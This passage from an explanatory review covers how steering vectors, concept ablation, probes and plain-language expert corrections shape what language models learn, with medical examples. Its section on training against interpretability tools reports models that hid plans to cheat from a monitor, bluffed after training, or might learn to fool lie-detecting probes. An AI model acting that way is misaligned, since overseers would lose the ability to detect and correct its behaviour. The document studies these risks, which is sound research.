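The drop with random vectors shows that not every disturbance during training would have helped. When Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds, the average gain was 3.9 points instead of 5.0, still far more than the variation between runs.

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of three Qwen models and four sets of tasks, all with the same settings. Some gains were tiny, such as 0.4 points on programming for the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest gains came when the reference answers were another model's long chains of reasoning, which looked very different from the student's own answers. In one case, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.1% to 33.5%. The vectors made little difference when the teachers answered without long reasoning.

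Programming was the main failure. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 45.6%, though there was almost no change across three seeds. Chen and colleagues compared their vector with one that pointed from the model's failed programs towards those that passed their tests. The two pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.45 on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (the same direction). Every program that passed also differed in form from the reference solution, so the reference vector may have captured much of one programmer's style. An expert's referral letters could cause the same problem, since a good letter need not resemble hers.

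The method also did little for Llama-3.2-3B, whose average gain over the four sets of tasks was 0.2 points. The researchers attribute this to the choice of layer. Steering at either of two other layers raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 1.2 points, while steering at the standard layer lowered it by 0.3. That explains part of the failure, but even the 1.2-point gain is much smaller than the Qwen models' gains.

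Chen and colleagues also tried vectors in reinforcement learning, where a model normally learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. They ranked the failed attempts by how closely their activations resembled those of correct answers, and gave the closer ones a small reward. Over three runs on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

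### Adding a trait so that the model does not learn it

Preventative steering looks almost the same but has the opposite purpose. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model on answers that showed an unwanted trait, added the vector for that trait during training, and removed it afterwards. The model then showed less of the trait than one fine-tuned without the vector.

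*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, trained on answers full of malicious advice. A judge model scored the trained model's replies for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with the "evil" vector. A random vector of the same length had hardly any effect. On milder data, training with the "evil" vector reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

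The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when the vector is added during training, the model does not have to change in the vector's direction to fit the data. Suppose a model's activation for malice is 1 and the training answers are most probable when it is 4. Ordinary training raises the activation to 4. If a researcher adds 3 during training, the total is already 4, so the weights need not change, and the activation is still 1 when the researcher stops adding the vector. If the researcher adds 5, the total is 6, which is too high, so training lowers the model's own activation to −1.

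The measurements of Grant and colleagues suggest that something like the case of adding 5 happened. At the start of ordinary training, each step would have pushed the activations further towards malice, but with the vector in place, each step pushed them away from it. After training, the model's own activations were further from malice than before. The vector also reduced malice in models that had already learned it, which a method that only prevented learning could not do.

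This is only part of the explanation. When the researchers trained the model without steering but removed the part of the training signal that ran along the "evil" direction, the model became almost as malicious as usual (scoring 89.6, compared with 90.0), so it could evidently learn the trait through other changes. When they reversed that part of the signal, the score fell to 0.5.

The method also has drawbacks. In one test, the malicious answers were written entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn if the method is selective. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals, but with the vector only 50.8% were. Stronger steering blocked malice almost completely, but it also blocked the capitals. The vector barely reduced a tendency to invent facts, lowering the score from 99.3 to 86.0.

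### Can both results be right?

In both experiments, the vector points from the model's own behaviour towards the answers in the training data. Preventative steering keeps the model from learning what the vector contains. By the same logic, Chen and colleagues' vectors should have kept their model from learning the reference answers, yet the model solved more problems.

They propose that the weights learn whatever the vector does not supply. A reference answer differs from the model's own in style and layout as well as in correctness. An average over a whole answer is likely to capture its style better than it captures any single step of reasoning, and on GSM8K the vectors for different questions pointed in much the same direction. If the vector supplied the style, more of the training could go into getting the answer right. On this account, the two methods do the same thing but differ in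 whether the vector contains something the developers want the model to learn.

Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations in the vector's direction, whereas fine-tuning with the vector moved them in a direction almost perpendicular to it. Adding the vector back at test time made the model trained with it perform worse, as one would expect if training had not relied on the model to produce the vector's shift itself.

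The programming results fit less well with the idea that the weights learn only what the vector leaves out. If that idea is right, training with a vector that pointed towards passing programs should have left the model with less to learn about passing tests. But when Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with this vector, its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.0%. The gain is small and came from the best of three vector strengths, so it may be chance. The researchers suggest testing whether vectors that steer an untrained model more strongly also leave less for the weights to learn, but they have not yet done so.

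If the account is correct, a researcher who made a vector for the nurse's sense of urgency and added it during training might prevent the model from acquiring that sense. A better choice would be a vector for her phrasing, made from pairs of letters with the same decision, one in her words and one in the model's. The urgency vector would be better added to the teacher, as in the method of Lu and colleagues, because the student then learns to reproduce its effect.

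### Removing a concept during training

Developers can also remove a concept during training, a method that Casademunt and other researchers introduced in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. A person or a helper model first identifies directions in the activations that correspond to an unwanted concept, such as gender in a task where it should not matter. Developers then remove the part of the activations along those directions as the model trains, so it has to fit the data without the concept. After training, the model runs without this removal.

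*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering, concept ablation and other methods in nine set-ups where the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. For example, one model was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and was meant to learn the French but not the recklessness. Methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait also tended to lose more of the wanted one. On average, preventative steering offered one of the better compromises among existing methods, and concept ablation a worse one. The paper's own method, which attaches extra weights that already produce the unwanted trait and discards them after training, did best. The size of its advantage is uncertain because results varied so much between set-ups.

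Medical records contain many signals that a model should not rely on. For example, a hospital's template for dying patients might help a model predict deaths there but be useless at other hospitals. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained models to predict from discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They used 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died.

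A sparse autoencoder broke the models' activations into thousands of features. A language model then read the passages where each feature was most active. If it judged in three separate runs that a feature reflected formatting or the removal of names and was unrelated to mortality, the researchers subtracted that feature's contribution from the activations. Unlike concept ablation fine-tuning, this method keeps the subtraction in the finished model, so the effect still depends on an intervention.

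The table compares three treatments of ClinicalBERT, a small model for medical text. The F1 score falls when the model misses deaths or raises false alarms.

| Treatment | F1, usual cut-off | F1, tuned cut-off | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.260 | 0.294 | 83.2% |
| Deleting artefacts from the notes first | 0.247 | 0.300 | 85.5% |
| Suppressing artefact features | 0.296 | 0.300 | 85.8% |

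Deleting the artefacts from the text worked almost as well as suppression here, except at the usual cut-off. Across the eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning in the paper's main results, suppression raised F1 in every one at the usual cut-off and in six at the tuned cut-off, and it raised AUROC in five. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from where the model's probabilities fall relative to the cut-off, and less of it from better ranking of patients. GPT-4, with no training on the task, had an F1 of 0.324, about the same as the best model with suppression.

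Suppressing the artefact features improved the predictions, while suppressing the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, which further supports the choice of features. But all the notes came from one institution, so the study could not test whether the method helps when a model moves to another hospital, which is the main reason for wanting it.

### Where experts come in

None of these experiments tested whether a model could learn an expert's tacit knowledge. Chen and colleagues took their reference answers from standard datasets or from other models. Lu and colleagues used automatic checks of the model's own answers, and Grant and colleagues used malicious data written by language models. Mu and Chen did draw on doctors' knowledge through discharge notes, but a language model labelled which features were artefacts, and no clinician checked the labels. Mu and Chen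 acknowledge that such features may carry valid clinical information. For instance, a doctor might know that colleagues use a certain template only when they are worried.

That kind of review would suit experts who cannot state their rules. A clinician could read a dozen passages in which a feature is active and say whether the feature relates to how ill the patient is. However, the features come from the model, and some may not match any concept she recognises.

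### Does the effect survive later training?

Developers often fine-tune a finished model again, for another task or on newer data. Glass and colleagues tested how this affects steering written into the weights. They edited five models by strengthening or weakening a direction, then trained them on ordinary data. The edit stayed almost entirely in place, but the behaviour could drift back towards what it had been, apparently because the later training produced the old behaviour by a different path. It drifted more when the later training worked against the edit, and some models changed much more than others.

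Finding the edit in the weights therefore does not confirm that steering still works, so developers have to test the model's behaviour again. Glass and colleagues did not study vectors that a model had learned from a steered teacher or by training under steering, so it is unknown whether those effects last longer. If a hospital later fine-tuned its model on thousands of notes in which indigestion was not a sign of anything more serious, it would need to retest the model on the bus driver's case.

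## Could experts correct a model's internal workings in plain language?

A nurse can sort notes for a probe or a steering vector without understanding activations, but a researcher still has to choose a layer, build the probe or vector and decide how to use it. Two proposals from early 2026 would leave most of this work to software. An expert would say in ordinary language what is wrong with a model's reasoning, and the software would find and change the parts responsible. One proposal, by Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, is a plan without results. The other is by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), which has tested parts of its proposal.

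### A doctor asks why

Barez set out the plan in January 2026 in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. It begins with a general practitioner who feels that a model's diagnosis is wrong and asks, "Why do you think that?" Current models may reply with a plausible story that has little to do with how they reached the diagnosis, as the people Nisbett and Wilson studied did when explaining themselves. Barez wants the doctor to get an account, in medical terms, of what happened inside the model. A good account helps her spot mistakes, even if it makes her trust the model less.

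A doctor who cannot list the rules she follows may still recognise a bad reason. In one example, the system explains that the model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group for which the assumption is wrong, and the explanation prompts her to say so.

The planned system has three parts. The target model gives the medical advice. An investigator model reads the target's activations and answers questions about them. An agent, also a language model, turns the doctor's words into technical steps and chooses the tools for each step.

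The investigator follows LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. Developers give the target a prompt with a known property, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter, and record the activations. They then train a second model to answer questions about those activations, such as which persona the target has adopted. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. Two later systems build on the idea. Activation Oracles use about a million training examples, and Predictive Concept Decoders reduce the activations to 16 concepts before answering, so that people can trace each answer to those concepts.

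Barez argues that developers can know how far to trust an investigator, because they know which properties they trained it to detect. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalising beyond the training examples as a difficulty for LatentQA. Developers can easily write a prompt that makes a model act like Harry Potter, but it is much harder to write one that makes the model share a nurse's unease about a grey, sweating patient.

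### One correction from start to finish

Suppose the doctor asks the target model whether a patient should have surgery. In Barez's example, the correction then goes through five stages:

1. The target computes its activations and makes a recommendation.
2. The doctor asks which biological factors it considered. The investigator reads the activations and answers that heart disease and age mattered most, but that hair colour and body mass index also played a part.
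3. The doctor says that hair colour should not matter. The agent turns this into a question with a required answer: "Is hair color influencing the decision?" "No." It also chooses a method and the part of the model to change.
4. The system changes the target's weights to make the investigator answer "No".
5. The investigator reads the target's activations on test cases to check that the answer is still "No".

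In the fourth stage, the investigator supplies the loss. Let h_θ(x) be the activations that the target, with weights θ, computes for patient x, and let q be the question about hair colour. A natural way to write the loss is

L(θ) = −log p("No" | h_θ(x), q),

where p is the probability that the investigator gives to the answer. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if p rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The investigator is itself a neural network, so a computer can work backwards through it and calculate how each of the target's weights affects the loss. This calculation is called backpropagation. It lets one sentence from the doctor determine how to change a very large number of weights, and she does not have to label any examples.

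However, the loss falls whenever the investigator becomes more likely to answer "No", whether the target has stopped using hair colour or still uses it in a form that the investigator no longer recognises. The fifth stage relies on the same investigator, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. A simpler test would be to change only the hair colour in a set of notes and see whether the recommendations change. Barez does plan to test the target's answers on new patients and to look for substitutes, such as date of birth, which the target might start to rely on after a correction about age.

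The investigator could also be wrong in the second stage. If a note mentions red hair, that will probably be detectable in the model's activations whether or not the model uses it. Barez therefore wants the system to switch off the suspected parts and see whether the recommendation changes. Even then, finding the right information inside a model may not be enough to correct it, as the attempts to steer a model that missed emergencies showed.

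Hair colour is an easy case because it should have no influence. In another of Barez's examples, the model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old with strong vital signs, and the doctor objects that it gives age too much weight. Deleting everything the model knows about age would be dangerous, since age often matters in surgery. Barez suggests that the agent ask the doctor what she means. She may be unable to give an exact answer, because weighing age against other factors is the part of her judgement she finds hardest to explain.

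### Eight questions without answers yet

Barez divides the plan into eight research questions, which in plain words are:

1. What might have led the model to this answer?
2. Which parts of the model produced it?
3. What do those parts really respond to? A part that seems to detect old age may detect medical risk. To find out, the system could compare a young patient who has many risk factors with an old patient who has few.
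4. How can the system explain this so that a doctor can judge it?
5. Which change would correct the fault with the least damage?
6. Did the change work, and did it break anything else?
7. Can the system detect when the model is making things up, especially after a change?
8. Does the correction survive clever prompts and further training?

Barez calls this a research agenda and reports no experiments. In the proposed tests, researchers would plant faults in models, such as a hidden trigger, a bias against one group or a false fact, so that they know the right answers. Experts would look for the faults with and without the system's explanations, and researchers would count how many the experts found each way.

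But a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability tools work on such models depends strongly on the training method used to plant the trait. Generating the training data in a different way made the trait harder to find. A system that finds a planted bias might therefore miss one that a model picked up from millions of medical records.

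Permanent corrections also make an expert's mistakes permanent, and one of Barez's own examples shows why that is dangerous. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the system's explanation is that the model neglected the flight and so missed jet lag, which Barez calls the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness, and breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. A doctor who accepted this explanation and changed the model to favour jet lag would put later patients at risk. Barez uses medicine only as an illustration, but the example is a good reason to have a second expert review each correction.

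The plan lists other difficulties. Experts may disagree, and two corrections that work separately may cause a new fault together. Running many tools for each correction could also be too slow for a conversation with a large model.

### Would the corrections last?

Barez expects these corrections to be more robust than ordinary training. In the plan, Barez rates robustness as low for training a model on instructions, medium for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and high for the plan's own approach. Barez argues that if the parts needed for a behaviour are gone, no prompt can bring it back.

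No measurements support this ranking, and the argument does not fit the hair-colour example. That correction adjusts the weights to lower a loss, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and removes no parts. Only the source of the loss is new. Other methods in the plan do erase concepts from the weights, but Barez acknowledges that neural networks are redundant, so another pathway may produce the same behaviour. The plan also cites *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, a 2024 paper that Barez co-wrote. Behaviour could also drift back after the weight edits that Glass and colleagues studied.

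Barez proposes a good test of robustness, which is to count how many training examples it takes to restore the old behaviour. To support the ranking, researchers would have to make the same correction by fine-tuning and by the new method, then compare the counts. A robust correction would also be harder to undo if it turned out to be wrong or outdated.

The questions and required answers may stay useful for longer than the changes to the weights because, like a file of the nurse's written corrections, they would not depend on any one model. Barez suggests that if twenty experts each correct their own copy of a model, developers could combine their questions and answers and use them to train future models.

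### Choosing what a training example teaches

Barez's system would correct a model after an expert notices a fault. In a February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes acting earlier, while the model is learning. He calls this intentional design. Software would show what a training example is about to teach the model, and plain-language feedback would determine which of those lessons the model learns.

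McGrath's example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have labels that a language model can write. For each word, the gradient g lists how the loss would change if each activation rose slightly. Training pushes the activations in the opposite direction, −g. The effect on feature k is then roughly

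a_k = average over words of z_k × (f_k · (−g)),

where f_k is the feature's direction and z_k is how active it is. A positive value means that training would strengthen the feature.

In an invented example with two activations, arithmetic has the direction (1, 0) and pirate speech the direction (0, 1). Both features have an activity of 1, and training on a text would push the activations by (2, 3). The scores are 2 for arithmetic and 3 for pirate speech, so the text would mostly teach the model to talk like a pirate. A user who complained about pirate speech would want to keep the effect on arithmetic and discard the effect on pirate speech.

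McGrath reports that the obvious solution, deleting the pirate part of the push to leave (2, 0), fails. The training texts are still full of pirate words, so the model can lower its loss by predicting them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview from March 2026, McGrath explains that the components that support pirate speech are spread throughout the model. If researchers block the direction at one layer, training strengthens the components in later layers instead. Grant and colleagues had a similar result with malice.

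To work, a method has to reduce how strongly training pushes the model to learn the unwanted lesson. Preventative steering does this by supplying the trait during training. Inoculation prompting does it by adding an instruction to the prompt. If developers wrote "Talk like a pirate" above every problem during training, the pirate words would already be probable, so training on them would change the weights less. Developers would leave the instruction out afterwards. However, they would have to choose the instruction beforehand and use it for every example. McGrath wants a language model to inspect each example's list of features and decide what to keep, guided by written principles or an expert's remarks.

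Goodfire says it has algorithms for making this selection, but the essay does not describe them. In the podcast, McGrath gives commercial and safety reasons for holding back details. Outsiders therefore cannot check the step the proposal depends on most.

If it works, a nurse could ask a model to learn the decisions in her referral letters but not the wording. However, the software can offer her only features it has found and labelled, and a feature may cover only part of a concept. In McGrath's example, changing how a model handles Monday may leave Tuesday as it was. Similarly, correcting the feature for metformin might not change the one for insulin.

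### What Goodfire could predict and change

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) has since studied a related task, predicting what a model will learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Before training, the researchers ran the pairs through a model, compared the concepts it computed for each answer, and predicted which behaviours training would strengthen. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the models went on to learn (R² = 0.9).

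The method found faults that nobody had looked for in a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. For example, training on the dataset made models more likely to answer harmful requests. The researchers traced this partly to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request disguised as fiction. When they changed the data or the training, the models' performance still improved by a similar amount, and the models did not become less safe.

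Other faults were harder to remove. The dataset also taught models to supply more web links on sensitive topics. These links made the answers look helpful, but almost all of them were invented. Goodfire reduced the number of invented links but could not get it back to the level before training. It also could not fully stop the models from flattering people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. As a check, the researchers planted mentions of goblins in the data, which led a model to mention goblins in about half of its answers. They were able to find and remove this fault.

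An expert could use such predictions before training begins. If a nurse compared hundreds of pairs of answers, the software might show her that her choices would mainly teach the model to write longer answers. She could then add pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Nobody has yet reported testing this with domain experts.

### A reward from the model's own activations

Goodfire's first full experiment, reported in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and started from about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to check the claims in Gemma's answers.

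The researchers used these judgements to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a passage that maintains, retracts or corrects it. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections. During reinforcement learning, the researchers multiplied this score by ratings of how readable and relevant the passage was.

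With the whole system running, Gemma produced 58% fewer hallucinations than before. The reduction had three sources:

- The trained model made fewer false claims even without the probes (10 percentage points).
- Inserting corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it prevented later mistakes (35 points).
- The corrections and retractions fixed some of the flagged claims themselves (13 points).

Only the first of these is a lasting change that works without reminders, so most of the improvement was not internalised. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained Gemma achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved when the researchers kept the corrections out of the text it was writing.

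The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become more reluctant to make claims. Its scores on ten standard tests stayed within about one point of their earlier values, except for a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma mishandled 42% of those. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any consistent mistakes it made would not show up in the results, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

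The experiment gives better evidence that activations can contain judgements that are missing from a model's output. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 possible corrections for each false claim, then picked the one rated best by either the probes or Gemma's own scores from 1 to 10. The corrections picked using the probes were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than those picked using Gemma's scores.

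Probes are also cheap. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. Experts' time is even more expensive, so developers could ask experts to judge a limited number of answers, train a probe on their verdicts, and use it to score the rest. But Gemini was judging facts it could look up, and it might be much harder to train a probe to recognise which patients would worry a nurse.

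### Does training on a tool ruin it?

Many safety researchers object to any use of interpretability tools in training. They want to reserve these tools for testing finished models. If developers also use a lie-detecting probe in training, the model may learn to lie in ways that the probe cannot detect, and it would then pass the test.

Training against a probe can lower the probe's score without changing the model's answers. Suppose the probe computes the score w · h from the activations h. If training works backwards through the probe, it can change h to h − εw, where ε is a small positive number. This lowers the score by ε times the squared length of w, but the model's answers can stay the same because later layers can learn to compensate. McGrath agrees that this way of training fails, and says in the podcast that researchers at FAR AI, a safety organisation, tried it and it failed immediately.

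Critics also cite an OpenAI experiment on models that write out their reasoning. When developers penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the models cheated less at first, but later went back to cheating without writing down their plans. The penalty applied to text rather than activations and did not involve backpropagation through a detector, so avoiding such backpropagation does not guarantee safety.

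Goodfire's main reply is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The student writes a text y, the frozen copy reads it, and the reward is

r(y) = probe(h_frozen(y)).

The student's own activations do not appear in this formula, so it can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. It could still word a false claim in a way that fools the probe, but in the hallucination experiment Gemini's checks found real improvement. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, although the researchers checked this in only one training run. They stopped training after about 360 steps. According to McGrath, when they trained the model too hard, it began to write nonsense before they saw any sign that it had learned to fool the probe. Goodfire describes the result in its summary of the experiment as "only a first data point".

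A frozen copy would not fix the problem with Barez's hair-colour correction. Any copy of the model can read the text needed to judge whether a claim is true, but the investigator has to read the target's own activations to tell whether hair colour influenced a recommendation. Barez's loss trains the weights that produce those activations, which is the arrangement McGrath warns against. The correction might still work, but nobody could rely on the investigator to confirm it.

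Training can also make a probe less accurate even when the training doesn't use the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to tell whether a model could derive the answer to a problem, then applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning. In ten runs where the model had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But a positive score was supposed to mean that the model could derive the answer, and after training the average score was positive even for problems where it could not. A hospital that kept using the old cut-off would therefore get false reassurance, even if the probe still ranked cases well. It would need newly labelled cases to set a new cut-off.

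Goodfire's second reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, because they have to run constantly. Developers can use slower tools, such as Activation Oracles or LatentQA, for testing before release. Barez's investigator is one of the slower tools, so a developer who used it to make corrections would need a different tool to check them. McGrath concedes that this separation is still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models store information may fail together.

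Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defends research on such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether measures based on activations are worse than others is an empirical question. Nanda thinks these measures may be the best way to teach a model to do the right thing for the right reasons. Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because this could teach a model to avoid being readable by any probe.

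Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, so critics may be protecting a test that does not work. Commenters on the post reply that the burden of proof should lie with those who want to use the technique. If bad behaviour disappears after training on activations, the model may just be hiding it, and developers would need a detector that was not used in training to find out. One commenter suspects that rewards without backpropagation are more dangerous, since they might teach a model to evade many probes instead of one. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the critics' case against the straightforward use of this training on language models, but still supports research into it.

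The two sides disagree less about what developers should do now. McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, say in the podcast that nobody should yet use these methods to train the most advanced models or to make a model less deceptive. They prefer problems like hallucination, where researchers can check the results in other ways. A hospital could check a correction about hair colour by changing the hair colour in the notes and comparing the model's recommendations. A correction based on a doctor's unexplained sense that something is wrong would be much harder to check.

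## How can internalised knowledge be told apart from imitation?

An expert's rule about who needs urgent care takes more testing than a correction about hair colour. A model that has internalised the rule should use it without being prompted, apply it to cases worded differently, limit it to cases where it holds, and keep using it over time. Developers can test each of these four behaviours. They can also test whether the model relies on a proxy, which is a fact it uses in place of the one that matters.

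Suppose developers train a model on the triage nurse's corrections of the bus driver's case ("He takes metformin, so he is diabetic. Get a heart tracing first") and similar ones. They want to know whether it has learned that older patients with diabetes and indigestion need a tracing. The bus driver's note is a poor test because he is grey and sweating, and a model might order a tracing for anyone in that state. The test notes should describe such patients without these warning signs. Developers also need the untrained model's answers to the same notes, in case it already knew the rule.

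### Five tests of one correction

| Test | What developers do | If the model has internalised the rule | What other results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reminder | Start a new conversation without the correction or any mention of the heart | It orders a tracing | If it does so only when someone asks about the heart, it can state the rule but does not recall it when needed |
| Change the surface | Write "insulin" for "metformin" and "burning after meals" for "indigestion" | It still orders a tracing | It has tied the rule to particular words |
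| Add cases where the rule does not apply | Describe the pensioner with diabetes and a cut thumb, and a healthy student with indigestion | It orders no tracing | It reacts to diabetes alone, or to indigestion alone |
| Look for proxies | Describe a patient with indigestion who takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and has no diabetes | It does not apply the rule | It has learned about the drug instead of the disease |
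| Retrain on something else | Train the model further on other material, then repeat the other tests | The results stay the same | It has lost the rule, or kept the rule and lost the exceptions |

Developers have to read the results together, because a model that orders a tracing for everyone passes the first two tests. Suppose the model ordered one for 30% of the patients who needed it and 20% of those who did not before training, and for 90% and 80% afterwards. Both rates rose by 60 points, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling the two groups apart. If the second rate had stayed at 20%, the model would have learned the distinction.

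A failure can have more than one cause. A model that misses the patient on insulin may have learned to apply the rule only to the word "metformin", or it may not have learned that insulin treats diabetes. Developers can find out which by asking it what insulin is for.

How to interpret the result also depends on the retraining material. If the tracings stop after training on letters from a skin clinic, the model has forgotten the rule. If they stop only after training on notes about harmless indigestion, the model has probably learned something from those notes that conflicts with the rule.

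All five tests depend on somebody knowing when the rule applies. If the nurse can only say "this one worries me", developers cannot write the exceptions. They could alter a note one detail at a time and ask her about each version. If the model's verdict changes where hers does, and only there, the model has probably learned something of what she responds to, even if she cannot name it.

### When a model must ignore something

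Proxies are especially hard to rule out when an expert tells a model to ignore a fact. Suppose a doctor tells a model to disregard age when it allocates places on an exercise programme. Even if developers also delete the date of birth, the model may infer a patient's age from mentions of retirement or grandchildren. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing a protected attribute does not work because other features also encode it.

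Checking the clues one at a time is not enough either. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that several clues can each pass a test for proxies and still reveal a person's group when combined. Suppose half the patients are over 70, and each of three clues is three times as common among them as among the rest. One clue raises the probability that a patient is over 70 from 50% to 75%. All three raise it to about 96%, if the clues are independent within each age group.

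Developers can test whether a model uses age, without finding every clue to it, by giving the model two versions of each note, one about an older person and one about a younger person. If the recommendations differ, the model is using age in some way. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses such pairs and requires the model to behave similarly on both, though not to use identical wording.

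*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that telling models to ignore biasing information, such as race or gender, did not remove the bias and occasionally made it worse. Models decided more fairly when they could consult a copy of themselves that had not seen the information.

### Would another attempt have done as well?

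A model that improves after a correction may only have needed another try. If it solves a type of problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts without any feedback.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Thirteen open models took turns as student and teacher on problems that a program could check. The student had up to ten attempts and stopped once it was right. After each wrong attempt, it tried again without comments, after reading its own comments, or after reading a teacher's comments. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the first attempt, in percentage points.

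| Task | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Students improved about half as much without feedback as with the best teacher. The difference may slightly overestimate the teachers' contribution, because the researchers picked the teacher that had worked best for each student.

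Differences between students explained 77–97% of the variation in improvement, while differences between teachers explained only 1–12%. If a model fails to improve after an expert's correction, the correction may still have been good. But a teacher's knowledge can matter on problems that are equally hard for students and teachers. On the linguistic puzzles, four models from Google's Gemma family solved 19.5% of the problems when the teacher did not have the answer and 46.3% when it did. An audit found that few of the teachers' replies gave the answer away. A domain expert correcting a model often knows the answer too.

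Feedback may help for reasons other than its content. İşcan (2026) tested this with a placebo in *Falsification, Not Exposure*. Three very small programming models got four new attempts at each task they had already failed eight times, for a total of 290 model-task pairs.

| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the tests it had failed | 26 |
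| The failed tests alone | 15 |
| Its failed program and placebo advice | 11 |
| Its failed program alone | 8 |

The placebo was a list of generic requirements with the same layout and number of points as the list of failed tests. The models solved 22 tasks only with the real list and 7 only with the placebo. If the content made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the real list would have a probability of

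Σ C(29, k) / 2²⁹ for k from 22 to 29 ≈ 0.004.

The content therefore seems to have mattered. But models that received it solved no more tasks than models that started afresh, so the content apparently only offset the harm of seeing the failed program. That harm fits Gumaan's finding that models tend to repeat failed commands in their context. The result is fragile, because the advantage over the placebo reversed in a smaller sample of 60 other combinations, and the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

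The design would suit experts' corrections. Developers could train one copy of a model on the nurse's corrections, a second on the same notes and verdicts with generic remarks such as "Consider the whole picture before deciding", and a third on her corrections attached to the wrong patients. If all three did equally well on new patients, her explanations would have added nothing, and the model would have learned from the verdicts or the extra practice.

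### How firmly does a model hold what it has learned?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold implanted facts. The facts were mostly false, so the model was unlikely to have believed them already. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tried three ways of implanting each fact in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3: a persuasive instruction, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the fact was true.

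They then set tasks that never mentioned the fact. For the cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The instruction and the documents both influenced these answers, while the direct edits mostly did not. This is a harder test than rewording a question, because the model has to apply the fact without being told it is relevant.

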